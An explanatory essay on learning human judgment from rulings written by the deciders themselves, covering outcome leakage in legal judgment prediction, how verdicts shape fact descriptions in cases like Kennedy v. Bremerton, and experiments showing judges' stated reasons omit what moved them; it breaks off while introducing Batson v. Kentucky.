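# Learning human judgment from records written by the person who decided

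## What a decider-written record is, and why models are trained on them

A decider-written record is a description of a case written by the person or body that decided it, after they had reached a decision or begun leaning towards one. Court rulings are the best-studied kind. Other examples are graders' comments on the marks they gave, moderators' logs of their own removals, and forms police officers fill in about their own actions. Researchers pair these descriptions with the decisions to train models that predict or imitate human judgment. The description and the decision come from the same source, which affects what a model can learn from them.

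A small claim from British Columbia shows the parts. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, bought flights between Vancouver and Toronto from Air Canada. According to the chatbot on the airline's website, travellers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued. Air Canada's staff later told Moffatt that the airline did not allow applications after travel. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), member Christopher Rivers found that the airline had negligently misrepresented its procedure and ordered it to pay C$812.02. The tribunal is an online body for civil disputes, not a court, but its rulings look much like a court's.

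All of these details come from the ruling, and outsiders have few other sources. Rivers decided the case from written submissions, so there is no hearing transcript. Under the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Access to Information and Privacy Policy* (2026), the public cannot see the parties' evidence or written arguments, though anyone may ask for the notice that opened the dispute and the response to it. The tribunal will keep the file only until the end of 2029. Press coverage such as CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information* retold the posted ruling. Rivers read everything the parties sent but chose to "refer only to the evidence and argument that I find relevant".

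Rivers is the *decider*. The *situation* is what happened between Moffatt and the airline, together with the screenshot of the chatbot's reply, the emails and the submissions that the two sides put before Rivers. The *decision*, or verdict, is the order to pay. The *description* is the part of the document where Rivers recounts the booking and the correspondence. The *stated reasons* are the grounds Rivers gives for the order, whether or not those grounds produced it. They cover the legal requirements for negligent misrepresentation, such as a duty of care and reasonable reliance on the misleading statement. Lawyers often call the whole document a judgment, but "ruling" or "opinion" is less likely to be confused with the mental act of judging.

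Courts commonly put all of this into one text. The rules of the European Court of Human Rights, for instance, require every ruling to contain the facts of the case, a summary of the parties' submissions, the legal reasons and the operative provisions (the binding part).

Some of the facts described in a ruling are themselves the judge's decisions. Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Legal Fact Prediction*, give the example of a Chinese landlord who sued a restaurant tenant for unpaid rent and other charges. The tenant's documents gave a move-out date of May 31, 2023, while the landlord's indicated that the tenant was still there on July 7. The judge found that the tenant had not left before July 7 and therefore owed rent for June. The July date appears in the ruling's facts section like any other fact, although the parties had disputed it and the judge had to decide it. Liu and colleagues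 point out that judges usually settle such facts only when they reach the decision itself. So a facts section can differ from earlier accounts even if the judge is unbiased, because it includes findings the judge had not yet made when those accounts were written.

### Who writes, and when

Two things about a description vary independently: who writes it, and whether it comes before or after the decision.

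| | Before the decision | After the decision, or once it leans one way |
|---|---|---|
| The decider, or staff acting for the decider | A court's summary of a pending application | A court's final ruling |
| Someone else | A party's brief; a transcript of the hearing | A news report of the ruling; facts that a dataset's makers rewrote |

Everything in the "before" column is a *pre-decision record*, a description fixed before the decision, whoever wrote it. The European Court of Human Rights produces several of these. When it takes up an application for examination, it often sends the government concerned a notice with a summary of the facts and some questions. In *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues collected these notices because the court publishes them, generally years before it rules. They estimate that roughly 15 to 20% of applications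 get one. The summary comes from the court but follows the applicant's version of events. If there is a hearing, the president of the chamber (the panel of judges dealing with the case) may also direct the registrar to make a verbatim record of the submissions, questions and replies. The parties can correct that record but can't change the meaning of what anyone said.

A description written before the decision can still be slanted. A lawyer writes a brief to favour the client's side, but does not know the verdict, so the brief is one-sided without giving away the outcome. The court's own early summaries are more of a problem. Medvedeva and colleagues note that the court's questions to the government often reflect how it characterises the complaint in law. In a Hungarian prison case from 2014, the court asked whether the applicants had suffered degrading treatment "on account of their cramped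 prison conditions". By calling the conditions "cramped", the court had already partly answered its own question.

The remaining combination is a record written afterwards by someone else. *LegalReasoner* (2025), which presents a dataset and method for legal reasoning by machine, used the court's reasoning and decision to rewrite the facts of each case so that they held enough information to reproduce that decision. GPT-4 and legal experts then screened the results for wording that gave the outcome away. Such screening can catch a telltale phrase, but it is less clear that it can undo the selection of facts, since the rewriters already knew the verdict when they decided which facts were enough.

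The name at the foot of a document is also a weak guide to who wrote it. According to *How Should a Judge Be* (2016), American federal appellate judges who supervise law clerks and edit their drafts are now more common than those who do their own writing, the reverse of a few decades ago. The US Social Security Administration formally divides the work in disability cases. Under its *Decision Writing Instructions*, the judge alone analyses the evidence and makes the findings, then gives instructions and a supporting rationale to a separate "decision writer", who drafts the text. The writer knows the decision and the reasons the judge provided, but may not know how the judge reached it, and can't include anything that influenced the judge but was left out of the instructions. The result still counts as a decider-written record because the writer acts on the decider's behalf.

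Forms and templates shape the text too. Nikitina (2022), in *Case Communication at the European Court of Human Rights*, found that lawyers in the court's registry, not the judges, write the notices to governments. These lawyers summarise and translate extracts from the application and fit them into one of two set structures. Nikitina adds that mistakes in the notices may carry over into the eventual ruling, which can quote the earlier papers. A ruling may therefore contain passages written before the decision as well as passages written to explain it.

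### Learning from pairs

Most systems trained on such material use supervised learning. The developer collects many past cases, each pairing an input with a correct output, and trains the model to predict the output from the input. Training adjusts the model's internal parameters to reduce a numerical measure of its error across all the cases. The developer then tests the model on cases it has not seen. For criminal cases, *Precedent-Enhanced Legal Judgment Prediction with LLM and Domain-Model Collaboration* (2023) writes the input as a fact description *f*, a sequence of words or word fragments, and the output as *j* = (*a*, *c*, *t*), where *a* is the article of law, *c* the charge and *t* the prison term. The training procedure is the same regardless of who wrote *f* or when.

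In practice, *f* usually comes from the same ruling as *j*. Researchers give the model the facts section and use the verdict as the label. Using the facts rather than the legal reasoning makes sense, because a model that needed the reasoning could be used only after most of the drafting was done. Court clerks consulted for *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (2021), a collection of Swiss rulings, estimated that the reasoning takes about 85% of drafting time and the facts about 10%, though the two are nearly even in criminal law. The facts look closer to what a lawyer might have before the ruling.

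But they are not what the lawyer has, and Medvedeva and colleagues proposed two terms to distinguish the tasks. *Forecasting* means predicting a decision from text that existed before it. *Classification* means recovering a decision from text that someone wrote afterwards. Both are usually called "legal judgment prediction", and models do much better at classification. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, reviewed 171 papers that set out to predict court decisions and found only 12 that used data suitable for forecasting.

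The tasks differ in *outcome leakage*, which is information about the decision that enters the model's input because somebody wrote the input with the decision in mind. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) describes the crudest form, in which the text given to the model contains the verdict. The verdict is easy to delete, but subtler leakage can remain, as it does in *Moffatt*. To win, Moffatt had to prove reliance on the chatbot's answer. Rivers formally accepts that point late in the ruling, among the reasons. But eleven paragraphs earlier, in the narrative of the booking, Rivers has already written that Moffatt bought the first ticket "relying on the information provided by the chatbot". A model given only the narrative would receive a finding in the claimant's favour as if it were background.

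### Value learning, and the pull of the archives

*Value learning* is more ambitious than predicting verdicts. It is the attempt to infer what people value, or would endorse, from their choices, ratings and explanations, so that a machine can act on it. A value learner treats each decision as evidence of the values behind it. For example, Rivers made the airline pay even though the correct policy was on another page of its website. Unless the law simply required that decision, it suggests Rivers thought customers should be able to trust what a company tells them without double-checking. With enough evidence like this, a system might work out how people would want it to handle a dispute unlike any in the archive.

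Inferring what someone values from a choice requires knowing what options they had. If a kitchen has run out of salad, a customer who orders soup hasn't shown a dislike of salad. A decider-written record gives the learner the choice and the chooser's later account of the options, so the learner has to assume that the options described are the ones the chooser had.

People use these archives anyway because few other sources offer so much evidence of considered human judgment on hard questions. One Chinese dataset, CAIL2018, holds more than two million cases. For *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) took 33,158 separate claims from the published rulings of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. Trained people made the decisions, usually after hearing both sides, and the decisions had consequences.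 Air Canada, for example, had 14 days to pay. A volunteer who rates an invented dilemma on a screen loses nothing by answering carelessly.

Pre-decision records would be better for many purposes, but they are scarce. Watson and colleagues report that researchers still largely cannot access the forms in which British workers and employers first set out their cases. Medvedeva and McBride found that elsewhere, access may require a fee or a visit in person, or extend only to the higher courts. The US Supreme Court is an exception because it publishes most of its filings. Liu and colleagues wanted to predict decisions from the evidence alone, but they had to take their lists of evidence from published rulings, so the lists still relied on the court's own descriptions. They started from 1,000 rulings and kept 657, partly because some described the evidence too vaguely to use.

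A model trained on these pairs may learn how people judge or how they justify their judgments. On archived rulings the two can be impossible to tell apart, since a model that has learned either one will often name the right verdict. The difference becomes apparent when a new dispute arrives that nobody has written up, and it matters when someone wants to use the model as a guide to what people care about.

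If the reasons a decider gives are the ones that led to the decision, learning the justification is a decent way to learn the judgment. But Watson and colleagues, citing earlier work by the legal scholars Pasquale and Cashwell, warn that models may merely learn "retrospective rationalisations". A *rationalization* here is a set of stated reasons composed to support a conclusion that something else produced. It need not be dishonest. A judge may see quickly which side ought to win, look for a legal argument for that result, find a good one and sincerely believe that the argument led them to it. A decision writer at the Social Security Administration who fills a gap in the judge's rationale with a sound argument is also rationalizing, though the conclusion is someone else's, and may be right about every point of law.

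## How a decision shapes the description of the facts

A judge can make a description fit a verdict without writing anything false, by leaving some facts out, settling disputed facts in one side's favour, describing some events in more detail than others, or choosing words that assume the conclusion. This is hard to spot in most rulings because the reader has only one description. In a split decision, however, the majority and the dissenters may each describe the same events, from the same case file, in support of opposite verdicts. *Kennedy v. Bremerton School District*, which the US Supreme Court decided six to three in 2022, is a stark example.

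### One coach, two descriptions

Mysyk (2023), in *Keeping Faithful to the Facts*, sets out the events that neither side disputed. Joseph Kennedy began coaching football at Bremerton High School, a public school in Washington State, in 2008. After each game he prayed at the 50-yard line. He was alone at first, but over several seasons most of the team joined him, and he began adding religious motivational speeches. He also sometimes held prayers in the locker room. The school district learned of this in 2015, when an opposing team's coach complimented the principal on it. In September the district sent Kennedy a letter telling him to stop taking part in religious activity with students. He largely complied, but his lawyer asked the district to let him pray silently at the 50-yard line after games, even with students nearby. The district did not agree, but Kennedy prayed there after games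 on October 16, 23 and 26. The district put him on paid leave, and he did not coach the following season.

Kennedy sued the district for violating his rights to free speech and to the exercise of his religion. The district argued that it had to avoid breaching the Establishment Clause, which bars the government from establishing a religion. The majority found for Kennedy in an opinion by Justice Neil Gorsuch, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote the dissent. Green (2024), in *First Amendment Imbalance*, remarks that a reader of the two opinions' summaries could think the justices were discussing different cases. Green worked on a brief supporting the district and so is not a neutral observer.

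The two accounts differ most obviously in what each justice left out or played down. Gorsuch concentrated on the three October games. He mentioned the earlier prayers and noted that nobody had complained about them in more than seven years, but he set them aside because the district had disciplined Kennedy only for praying after those three games. Sotomayor objected that the majority was ignoring Kennedy's years of leading players in prayer at the same spot, along with what she called "severe disruption to school events". Her own account can also mislead. She printed three photographs of Kennedy praying among other people, and a commentator in National Review pointed out details about two of them that a quick reader would miss. The first shows players from both teams and was taken before the district's letter, but its caption gives no date. In the second, from October 16, every player around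 Kennedy is from the opposing team, a detail Sotomayor gives on the previous page.

Mysyk counts six factual disputes between the opinions, from pressure on students to Kennedy's contacts with the media. One is whether Kennedy was on duty when he prayed. Gorsuch wrote that he prayed during a period when staff were free to talk to a friend, book a restaurant table or check their email. Sotomayor wrote that he was "on the job as a school official", in a passage quoted in Washington State Bar News' *A First Amendment Clash at Midfield* (2022). The district marked Kennedy down in its evaluation for 2015 for failing to supervise students after games, which is some evidence for her version. But the district was already disciplining Kennedy when it wrote that evaluation, so the evaluation is also a record written by the decider.

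The lower court had decided the case by summary judgment, which lets a court rule without a trial if the parties have no genuine dispute about any fact that matters. Mysyk argues that the justices should therefore have sent the case back for a jury to decide the facts, and that each side instead resolved them to suit its conclusion. But the commentator in National Review thinks the justices disagreed about which facts were relevant, not about what had happened. That seems right about the years of team prayer, which both opinions acknowledge, but less plausible about whether Kennedy was on duty.

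Both justices also varied the level of detail. Gorsuch listed very specific things an employee might do after a game but said little about the players. Paulson (2022) notes in *Dueling facts* that the majority mentioned students sometimes asking to pray alongside the coach but did not convey the scale of it. Sotomayor described Kennedy holding players' helmets in the air and giving speeches while the players knelt around him. Gorsuch also condensed several events into one phrase when he opened by saying that Kennedy "lost his job" over a quiet prayer. The phrase covers paid leave, a poor evaluation and a season in which Kennedy did not coach, and it makes the district's response sound simpler and harsher than the full sequence does.

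The justices also choose different adjectives. In Gorsuch's account Kennedy offers a "quiet prayer of thanks", and in Sotomayor's he conducts "demonstrative prayers". Witnesses could at least confirm or deny that the prayers were quiet. But the majority also calls them "private", and in American law the protection for a public employee's speech depends partly on whether the employee was speaking as a private citizen or as part of the job. Calling the prayers private while describing the facts therefore answers one of the legal questions. Sotomayor's "school official" favors the opposite answer just as strongly.

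The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that ruled against Kennedy in 2021, called the same prayers "public speech of an overtly religious nature" (Education Week, 2021). Yet in the account of the October games that Green quotes, Gorsuch borrowed the phrases "no one joined him" and "brief, quiet prayer" from the Ninth Circuit, so the two descriptions differ in the sentences around those phrases.

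Police officers and trial judges often use words that, like "private," contain a judgment about the facts. An officer who calls a driver's reach towards the floor "furtive" is also attributing a motive, the wish to hide something, which helps to justify a search. A trial judge who calls a witness "credible" is saying whom to believe. A reader can't tell from either word how the driver moved or what the witness did.

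Each opinion in *Kennedy* describes the facts in a way that supports its verdict, but we can't tell from the opinions whether the description or the verdict came first. Commentators chose the case because its descriptions differ so widely, so it is a poor guide to how much they differ in ordinary rulings. Mysyk expects some contrast between any majority and any dissent, since lawyers routinely highlight the facts that help them. A judge may write a one-sided description because a leaning has changed what the judge believes, because emphasizing certain facts has practical advantages, or because the law makes only some facts relevant.

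### A leaning changes how the evidence looks

Psychologists who study *coherence-based reasoning* argue that people reason from conclusion to evidence as well as from evidence to conclusion. As a conclusion starts to form, people re-evaluate the evidence until it fits. The psychologist Keith Holyoak and the legal scholar Dan Simon tested this in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction* (1999) by having students play the part of judges.

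The case was an invented libel suit. Jack Smith, an investor in a software company called Quest, posted a pessimistic message about the company on an online bulletin board. Quest's share price collapsed, the company went bankrupt, and it sued Smith. The two sides disagreed on six points:

- whether the message was well founded
- whether it caused the collapse
- whether Smith acted out of spite or to protect other investors
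- whether Smith had broken a company regulation
- whether society should regulate speech on the internet
- whether the internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it doesn't

Fifty-four students answered questions that matched these points before they knew anything about the case. Each question was set in a separate context with different people and companies, and the students answered on a scale from −5 to 5. After a few minutes on another task, they read about Quest, gave a verdict and rated the points again, now as arguments made by the two parties. Holyoak and Simon converted the ratings into a score on which positive numbers favoured Quest. Their main analysis excluded six students who had switched sides partway through, leaving 48.

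The students split almost evenly, 26 for Quest and 22 for Smith, yet three-quarters of them rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Before reading the case, the students who later sided with Quest had an average score of 0.37, and those who later sided with Smith had an average of −0.20. Afterwards, the averages were 1.42 and −1.56.

These averages don't prove that the verdict influenced the ratings, because a student who found Quest's arguments better would rate them higher and then decide for Quest. The correlations between the points are better evidence. Smith's motive has no logical bearing on whether the internet resembles a newspaper, and the students' ratings on the two were almost uncorrelated before the case (0.03), but after the verdict the correlation was 0.47. Of the 21 correlations among the six points and the verdict, 2 were significantly positive before the case and 20 were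 afterwards. The students also mildly approved of both the newspaper and the telephone comparison at first, but ended up liking the one that suited their verdict and rejecting the other.

Holyoak and Simon also tested when the change happened. They told some of the students to hold off on a verdict until they had heard another judge's ruling in a related case, which never came. Meanwhile, the researchers asked these students which way they were leaning and how they rated the arguments. The ratings had already shifted by then, and they did not shift significantly further once the students gave a verdict. So the students were not changing their ratings just to defend a verdict they had already given. Notes that a judge makes halfway through a case may therefore already favour one side.

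The proposed mechanism is a network whose nodes are beliefs and possible verdicts. Beliefs that support each other have positive links, and beliefs that conflict have negative ones. Influence travels both ways along each link. If a student slightly favours regulating the internet, that strengthens "Quest should win", which in turn strengthens "Smith acted out of spite" and weakens "Smith wanted to protect other investors". These adjustments feed back into one another until the network settles, with one set of beliefs strong and its rivals weak. A small difference at the start can determine which set ends up strong. In the experiment, the two groups clearly differed on only one early question, whether the law should regulate communication over the internet. Students who later supported Quest averaged 1.96 on it, and those who later supported Smith averaged −1.09. When Holyoak and Simon later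 varied the information that students received on one point, ratings of points with little or no connection to it also changed. This is better evidence of cause and effect than the correlations are.

People may not notice that they have changed their minds. In a smaller experiment, 19 students rated the points, read the case a week later, and after one more week tried to recall their original ratings. Those who had decided for Smith remembered an average score of −1.32, but had actually averaged −0.30. Those who had decided for Quest remembered their ratings accurately. With so few people, the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance. A follow-up study, *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories*, found that when participants changed their preferred decision, their assessment of the facts changed too.

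The theory predicts that real judges will write rulings in which nearly every contested point favours the winner, and that they will sincerely see the case that way. Both opinions in *Kennedy* fit this prediction. But the students rated arguments rather than writing an account of the facts, spent under an hour on the task, had no legal training and had nobody to answer to. The same mechanism may operate in judges, but we can't estimate the size of its effect in a courtroom from its size in a classroom.

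### What a judge can gain from different facts

A judge may also have reasons to write something other than what the evidence shows. The legal realists, American scholars who studied what judges do in practice, not just what the rules require, took this possibility seriously. Jerome Frank, a realist and federal appeals judge, was the best-known sceptic about facts. He wrote in 1951 that when witnesses contradict each other on a crucial point, the trial judge is free to believe either of them. He thought this "fact discretion" was usually "almost boundless" because higher courts seldom interfere.

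In *Judicial Fact Discretion*, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2008) turn Frank's idea into an economic model. They imagine a company whose explosives injure a neighbour or damage the neighbour's property.

1. The true harm is a number *h* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
2. A judge drawn at random from a pool sees *h* exactly.
3. The judge then reports a harm *h′*, which may differ from *h*. Evidence is soft enough to allow this, because witnesses conflict and documents are ambiguous. A bigger gap is harder to justify, so it costs the judge *c*(*h′* − *h*)²/2. The number *c* is small in complicated cases, where there are many details to emphasise or neglect.
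4. The law converts the reported harm into damages *d*. Where the law is settled, damages equal the reported harm, so *d* = *h′*.

One motive for misreporting is that the judge wants a particular outcome. Some judges sympathise with victims, some with companies, and some want to award exactly the harm done. Write *w* for the award a judge would like to make. The judge's total loss is (*d* − *w*)²/2 for missing that target, plus *c*(*d* − *h*)²/2 for bending the facts. The award that makes this loss smallest is

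*d* = (*w* + *ch*) / (1 + *c*)

which is a weighted average of what the judge wants and what really happened. Take a true harm of 0.5 and a *c* of 1. A judge who would like to award 0.9 awards 0.7, and one who would like to award 0.1 awards 0.3. If bending the facts gets easier and *c* drops to 0.25, the awards move out to 0.82 and 0.18. For a given true harm, the variance of awards (a measure of how widely they spread) is the variance of *w* divided by (1 + *c*)². Gennaioli and Shleifer conclude that nobody can predict an award reliably from the true facts, but that anyone who also knows the judge's preferences can do much better.

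The rulings would show no sign of this. The first judge reports a harm of 0.7 and awards 0.7, while the second reports 0.3 and awards 0.3. Someone who reads only the rulings will find that each judge awarded exactly the harm suffered, as the law requires, and could easily conclude that they agree about everything.

The other motive is fear of reversal. American appeals courts rarely revisit a trial judge's findings of fact, but they do check whether the judge applied the law correctly. When the law is settled, fear of reversal has no effect, because the judge can reach any award by finding the harm that goes with it. Gennaioli and Shleifer therefore consider a situation in which earlier cases have settled only that no harm means no damages and maximum harm means full damages. A judge who reports something in between has no exact precedent, and an appeals court with a bias of its own can overturn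 the award. Reporting either extreme is safe. For example, if earlier cases have left open whether the law compensates mental suffering, a higher court can reverse a ruling that it does not, but would rarely revisit a finding that the victim did not suffer.

This affects even a judge with no bias. Suppose the true harm is 0.3, *c* is 0.5, the judge's loss from a reversal is 1 on the same scale, a quarter of appeals courts favour victims and a quarter favour companies. An honest report risks reversal half the time, and its expected loss is about 0.57. The expected loss from finding no harm is about 0.07. So a judge who would prefer to award 0.3 writes that there was no harm.

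Lawyers can anticipate what a judge will find convenient to write, and this can influence their briefs before there is any decision. In the model, when the law is settled and the judge is unbiased, both sides do best to state the harm truthfully. When the law is unsettled, they may claim extreme levels of harm because the judge needs an extreme.

Gennaioli and Shleifer illustrate both motives with *Garratt v. Dailey*, a Washington State case from the 1950s. Brian Dailey, aged five, moved a garden chair as Ruth Garratt was about to sit down, and she fell and hurt herself. The trial judge accepted the boy's story that he had tried to push the chair back under her, and ruled for him because he had not meant any harm. The appeals court held that Dailey could be liable without wishing harm if he knew the likely result, and it sent the case back. After reviewing the evidence and hearing more argument,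 the judge found that the boy had known, when he moved the chair, that Garratt would try to sit where it had been.

The judge may have disliked a lawsuit against a small child and at first believed the version that would end it, or may have wanted findings that made each legal standard easy to apply. Gennaioli and Shleifer allow that there may also be innocent explanations. One possibility is that the judge was responding to the appeals court, which had specifically asked for clarification of what the boy knew.

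Gennaioli and Shleifer also warn that the summaries of facts in judicial opinions "cannot be trusted", and expect the worst mismatches in new areas of law where a lot depends on the facts. A model can only show what would follow if judges behaved in a certain way. As evidence that judges do behave that way, Gennaioli and Shleifer cite a 2007 study of American criminal sentencing by Schanzenbach and Tiller. It found that judges appointed by Democratic presidents gave shorter sentences for street crimes than those appointed by Republicans, despite national guidelines. Judges seemed to do this partly through their findings of fact, especially when their preferences conflicted with those of the court above them.

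In this model, appeals courts accept the reported facts as true. Shahshahani's *The Fact-Law Distinction* drops that assumption and lets the appeals court suspect that the trial court has distorted the facts. Suppose a trial court thinks the speed limit should be 60 miles per hour, the appeals court thinks it should be 50, and a driver was doing 52. The trial court can't acquit by declaring a limit of 60, because the appeals court would overrule it on the law. But it can find that the driver was doing 48. If the appeals court doesn't believe this, it can still convict the driver by setting the limit just below 48, but every later driver would then face a limit that the appeals court considers too low.

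Shahshahani formalises the problem as a game with three moves. First, both courts see a paper record, such as a police report, which gives an approximate speed. The true speed lies within some margin of that figure, and only the trial court learns what it is. The trial court then reports a speed, and is worse off if its report differs from the paper record. The appeals court must accept any reported speed within the margin as the basis for the case. Finally, the appeals court sets the rule. Each court wants the right result in this case and a good rule for future ones.

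The appeals court's choice depends on how sure it is that the driver broke the 50 limit. Moving the limit from 50 to 48 makes the rule worse by 2 miles per hour. If the court is 90 percent sure, Shahshahani's payoffs imply that the move is worthwhile only if a correct result in this case matters more to the court than an error of 2.5 miles per hour in the rule. The trial court can work this out too, and it decides how far to distort the facts accordingly.

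Trial courts in the model do not always report truthfully. They depart from the paper record more often when they care more about the case or when its outcome depends heavily on specific facts, and less often when the appeals court cares more. Some departures may correct errors in the paper record rather than distort the facts. When neither court randomises its choices, the appeals court always gets the rule it wanted, because the threat to bend the law is enough. Outsiders see a perfectly consistent rule but not the threat. When the courts randomise, the appeals court sometimes reverses the trial court, and the result can be a rule that both courts dislike.

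A preference for one outcome could explain how the Supreme Court described the facts in *Kennedy*, but fear of reversal can't, because no higher court reviews the Court's decisions.

### Relevance

Even an impartial judge with nothing to gain would leave most of the file out of a ruling, because a ruling is supposed to contain the facts that bear on the legal question. Appellate judges may trim further to make a legal principle stand out. Most trimming is much milder, but Gennaioli and Shleifer mention Benjamin Cardozo's opinion in *MacPherson v. Buick*, a famous case about a manufacturer's liability for a defective car, as one where it seriously mischaracterised the facts.

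Which facts are relevant depends on the legal test, and in *Kennedy* the two sides used different tests. The majority looked at the district's stated grounds for disciplining Kennedy, so only the three October games mattered. Sotomayor asked whether the school would appear to endorse religion, given the context and history, so the years of team prayer were essential. The commentator in National Review defends the majority by imagining a second coach who has never prayed with players and starts doing exactly what Kennedy did in October. The commentator argues that it would be strange if the Constitution allowed one coach's prayer and forbade the other's. A supporter of the dissent could reply that the players had knelt around Kennedy for years and might well see his prayers differently.

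The two sides' descriptions can differ without either side being dishonest, but the choice of test did much to decide the case. Kennedy's position looks strong if only the October games count, and much weaker if the history counts too. A reader who sees which facts a justice selected can guess the test, and from the test can guess who won, even if every sentence in the description is accurate.

The same thing happens in non-political cases. Suppose a claimant has to prove that a company owed a duty of care, breached it, and caused a loss by doing so. A judge who rules for the claimant has to address all three points, but one who rules for the company can stop at the first that fails. If the claimant lost nothing, the judge has little reason to describe how carefully the company behaved. So a facts section that covers the duty, the breach and the loss in detail suggests that the claimant won,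 while one that describes the loss but hardly mentions the company's conduct suggests that the company won. When a judge dismisses a claim because it was filed too late, the description may contain little except dates.

Many judges cover every point anyway in case of an appeal, which weakens the signal. Where the signal remains, deleting loaded words won't remove it, because part of it comes from what the judge didn't need to mention. A fair summary written when the claim was filed would have had to cover all three points, since nobody knew yet which would fail.

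## Whether written reasons report what moved the decider

A ruling also contains the judge's stated reasons, which may not be what produced the verdict. Researchers can test this by changing a detail that should have no effect, then checking whether the verdicts change and whether the judges mention the detail. Spamann and Klöhn (2016) did this with US federal judges in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*.

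The judges had 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real one at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, a United Nations court that tried war crimes from the 1990s. The defendant was a general who had sent ammunition, fuel and officers to an army fighting in neighbouring Bosnia, knowing that it was murdering civilians. A trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting those crimes. The lawyers' written arguments concentrated on the legal question of whether the general's help had to be "specifically directed" at the crimes or only had to contribute substantially to them.

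A computer randomly assigned each judge one of two defendants and one of two precedents. This made four versions of the case (a 2 × 2 design), so the researchers could measure the effect of the defendant separately from the effect of the precedent. The two defendants had given essentially the same help. Borislav Vuković was a Serb who had gone on to chair a nationalist party and had publicly mocked the tribunal. Ante Horvat was a Croat who had become vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission and had expressed deep regret for the bloodshed. Remorse can justify a shorter sentence, but it has no bearing on whether someone committed the crime. The precedents were earlier decisions by the tribunal's appeals chamber, and neither was strictly binding. One rejected the "specifically directed" requirement after more than twenty pages of discussion, and the other included it in a short definition.

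The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the share who upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points depending on which of the two generals was the defendant. Law professors surveyed by Spamann and Klöhn had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but not what kind of man the general was.

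*Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020) reprints what most of these judges wrote. Seventeen of them had the precedent that favoured upholding the conviction. All seven who read about Vuković upheld it, but only four of the ten who read about Horvat did. Of the six who reversed Horvat's conviction, two wrote that the law required specific direction after all, two that his help had not contributed enough to the crimes, and one that there was no conclusive proof he had wanted civilians attacked. The sixth gave no reason. Any of these arguments would look normal in a real opinion. One judge did mention Horvat's attitude ("whatever remorse he expresses after it was over"), but only to dismiss it, and upheld the conviction.

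### How far the result goes

Spamann and Klöhn give the number of judges as 32, while Posner and Saran (2025) give 31 in *Judge AI*, which repeated the experiment with a language model. Probably 32 judges submitted an answer, but one wrote only that there had not been enough time to form a view. The reprint omits that judge and two more who may have seen two versions of the case after an iPad froze, which leaves 29.

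If the number is 32, about 16 judges read about each general. A gap of 45 points would then turn up less than one time in a hundred if the defendant made no difference. But I calculate roughly that the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 75 points, and small experiments with striking results tend to exaggerate them. With so few judges, Spamann and Klöhn could also easily have missed a moderate effect of precedent.

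Spamann and colleagues later ran the experiment in six more countries, bringing the total to 299 judges, including the 29 Americans. The gap between the two generals was now nine percentage points, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .06). The American judges account for a good part of that gap, so among the other 270 it was probably nearer five points. Some judges outside the United States received a much stronger precedent, the tribunal's own acquittal in the case on which the experiment was based, with the names disguised. Even so, they upheld the conviction only six points less often than judges who read the opposing precedent. Overall, 81% of judges upheld the conviction, possibly because the crimes were so grave, which left little room for other factors to matter.

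Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, then gave 61 federal judges an ordinary car accident case and found no evidence that sympathy affected their decisions, and at best weak evidence that the law did. In a broader review, *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017) concluded that several factors outside the law do influence judges. Sympathy probably sways some judges in some kinds of cases, but by much less than 45 points on average.

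If the small average effect means that nine judges in a hundred would have decided differently had the general been the other man, the other 91 may have given perfectly accurate reasons. The number who would have decided differently could be higher if some judges reacted in the opposite direction and cancelled others out. The experiment shows that the group's reasons leave something out, but it doesn't show which judges left it out.

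It also gives a weak hint that the judges who cite a precedent are the ones it influenced. Among judges who mentioned the precedent in their reasons, the gap between those who had the strongest precedents on each side was eleven points, about twice the gap among judges overall. But a difference of this size could easily be chance (p = .14).

These reasons were also much thinner than a real opinion, averaging 172 words across the seven countries and 94 in the United States. The judges were anonymous, and nobody could appeal. But the American judges had received an article on judges' biases as advance reading, which might have made them more alert to their own.

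### Finding an acceptable reason

Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, studied how serving Chinese judges justify decisions influenced by improper considerations. In one case, the judges had to set a tenant's compensation after a landlord was late in letting the tenant move in. They awarded more when the description of the landlord suggested poor moral character, although the landlord's character did not affect the tenant's loss. According to Katz's summary in *Reducing Sympathy Bias*, the judges interpreted vague standards, legal concepts and the facts themselves in ways that supported the award. The discretion over facts that worried Jerome Frank is therefore only one way to justify a biased decision, since a judge may still have room to interpret a word like "reasonable" when the facts are fixed.

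Katz's own experiments covered 300 laypeople and 339 legal practitioners. In one scenario, somebody had left plastic containers of drinking water outdoors, and participants had to decide whether this was "littering" under a definition they were given. Some read that the water was for hikers, others that it was for drug smugglers. Sympathy affected the laypeople's decisions in all four scenarios and the practitioners' in two. The practitioners' decisions shifted even when their written reasons didn't mention the detail that had changed.

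Race is a more serious test because the law forbids lawyers to rely on it. In an American trial, each side can use peremptory challenges to remove a certain number of potential jurors without explaining why. Since *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), however, prosecutors may not use them to remove jurors because of their race, and if the defence accuses a prosecutor of doing so, the prosecutor may have to give a reason unrelated to race.

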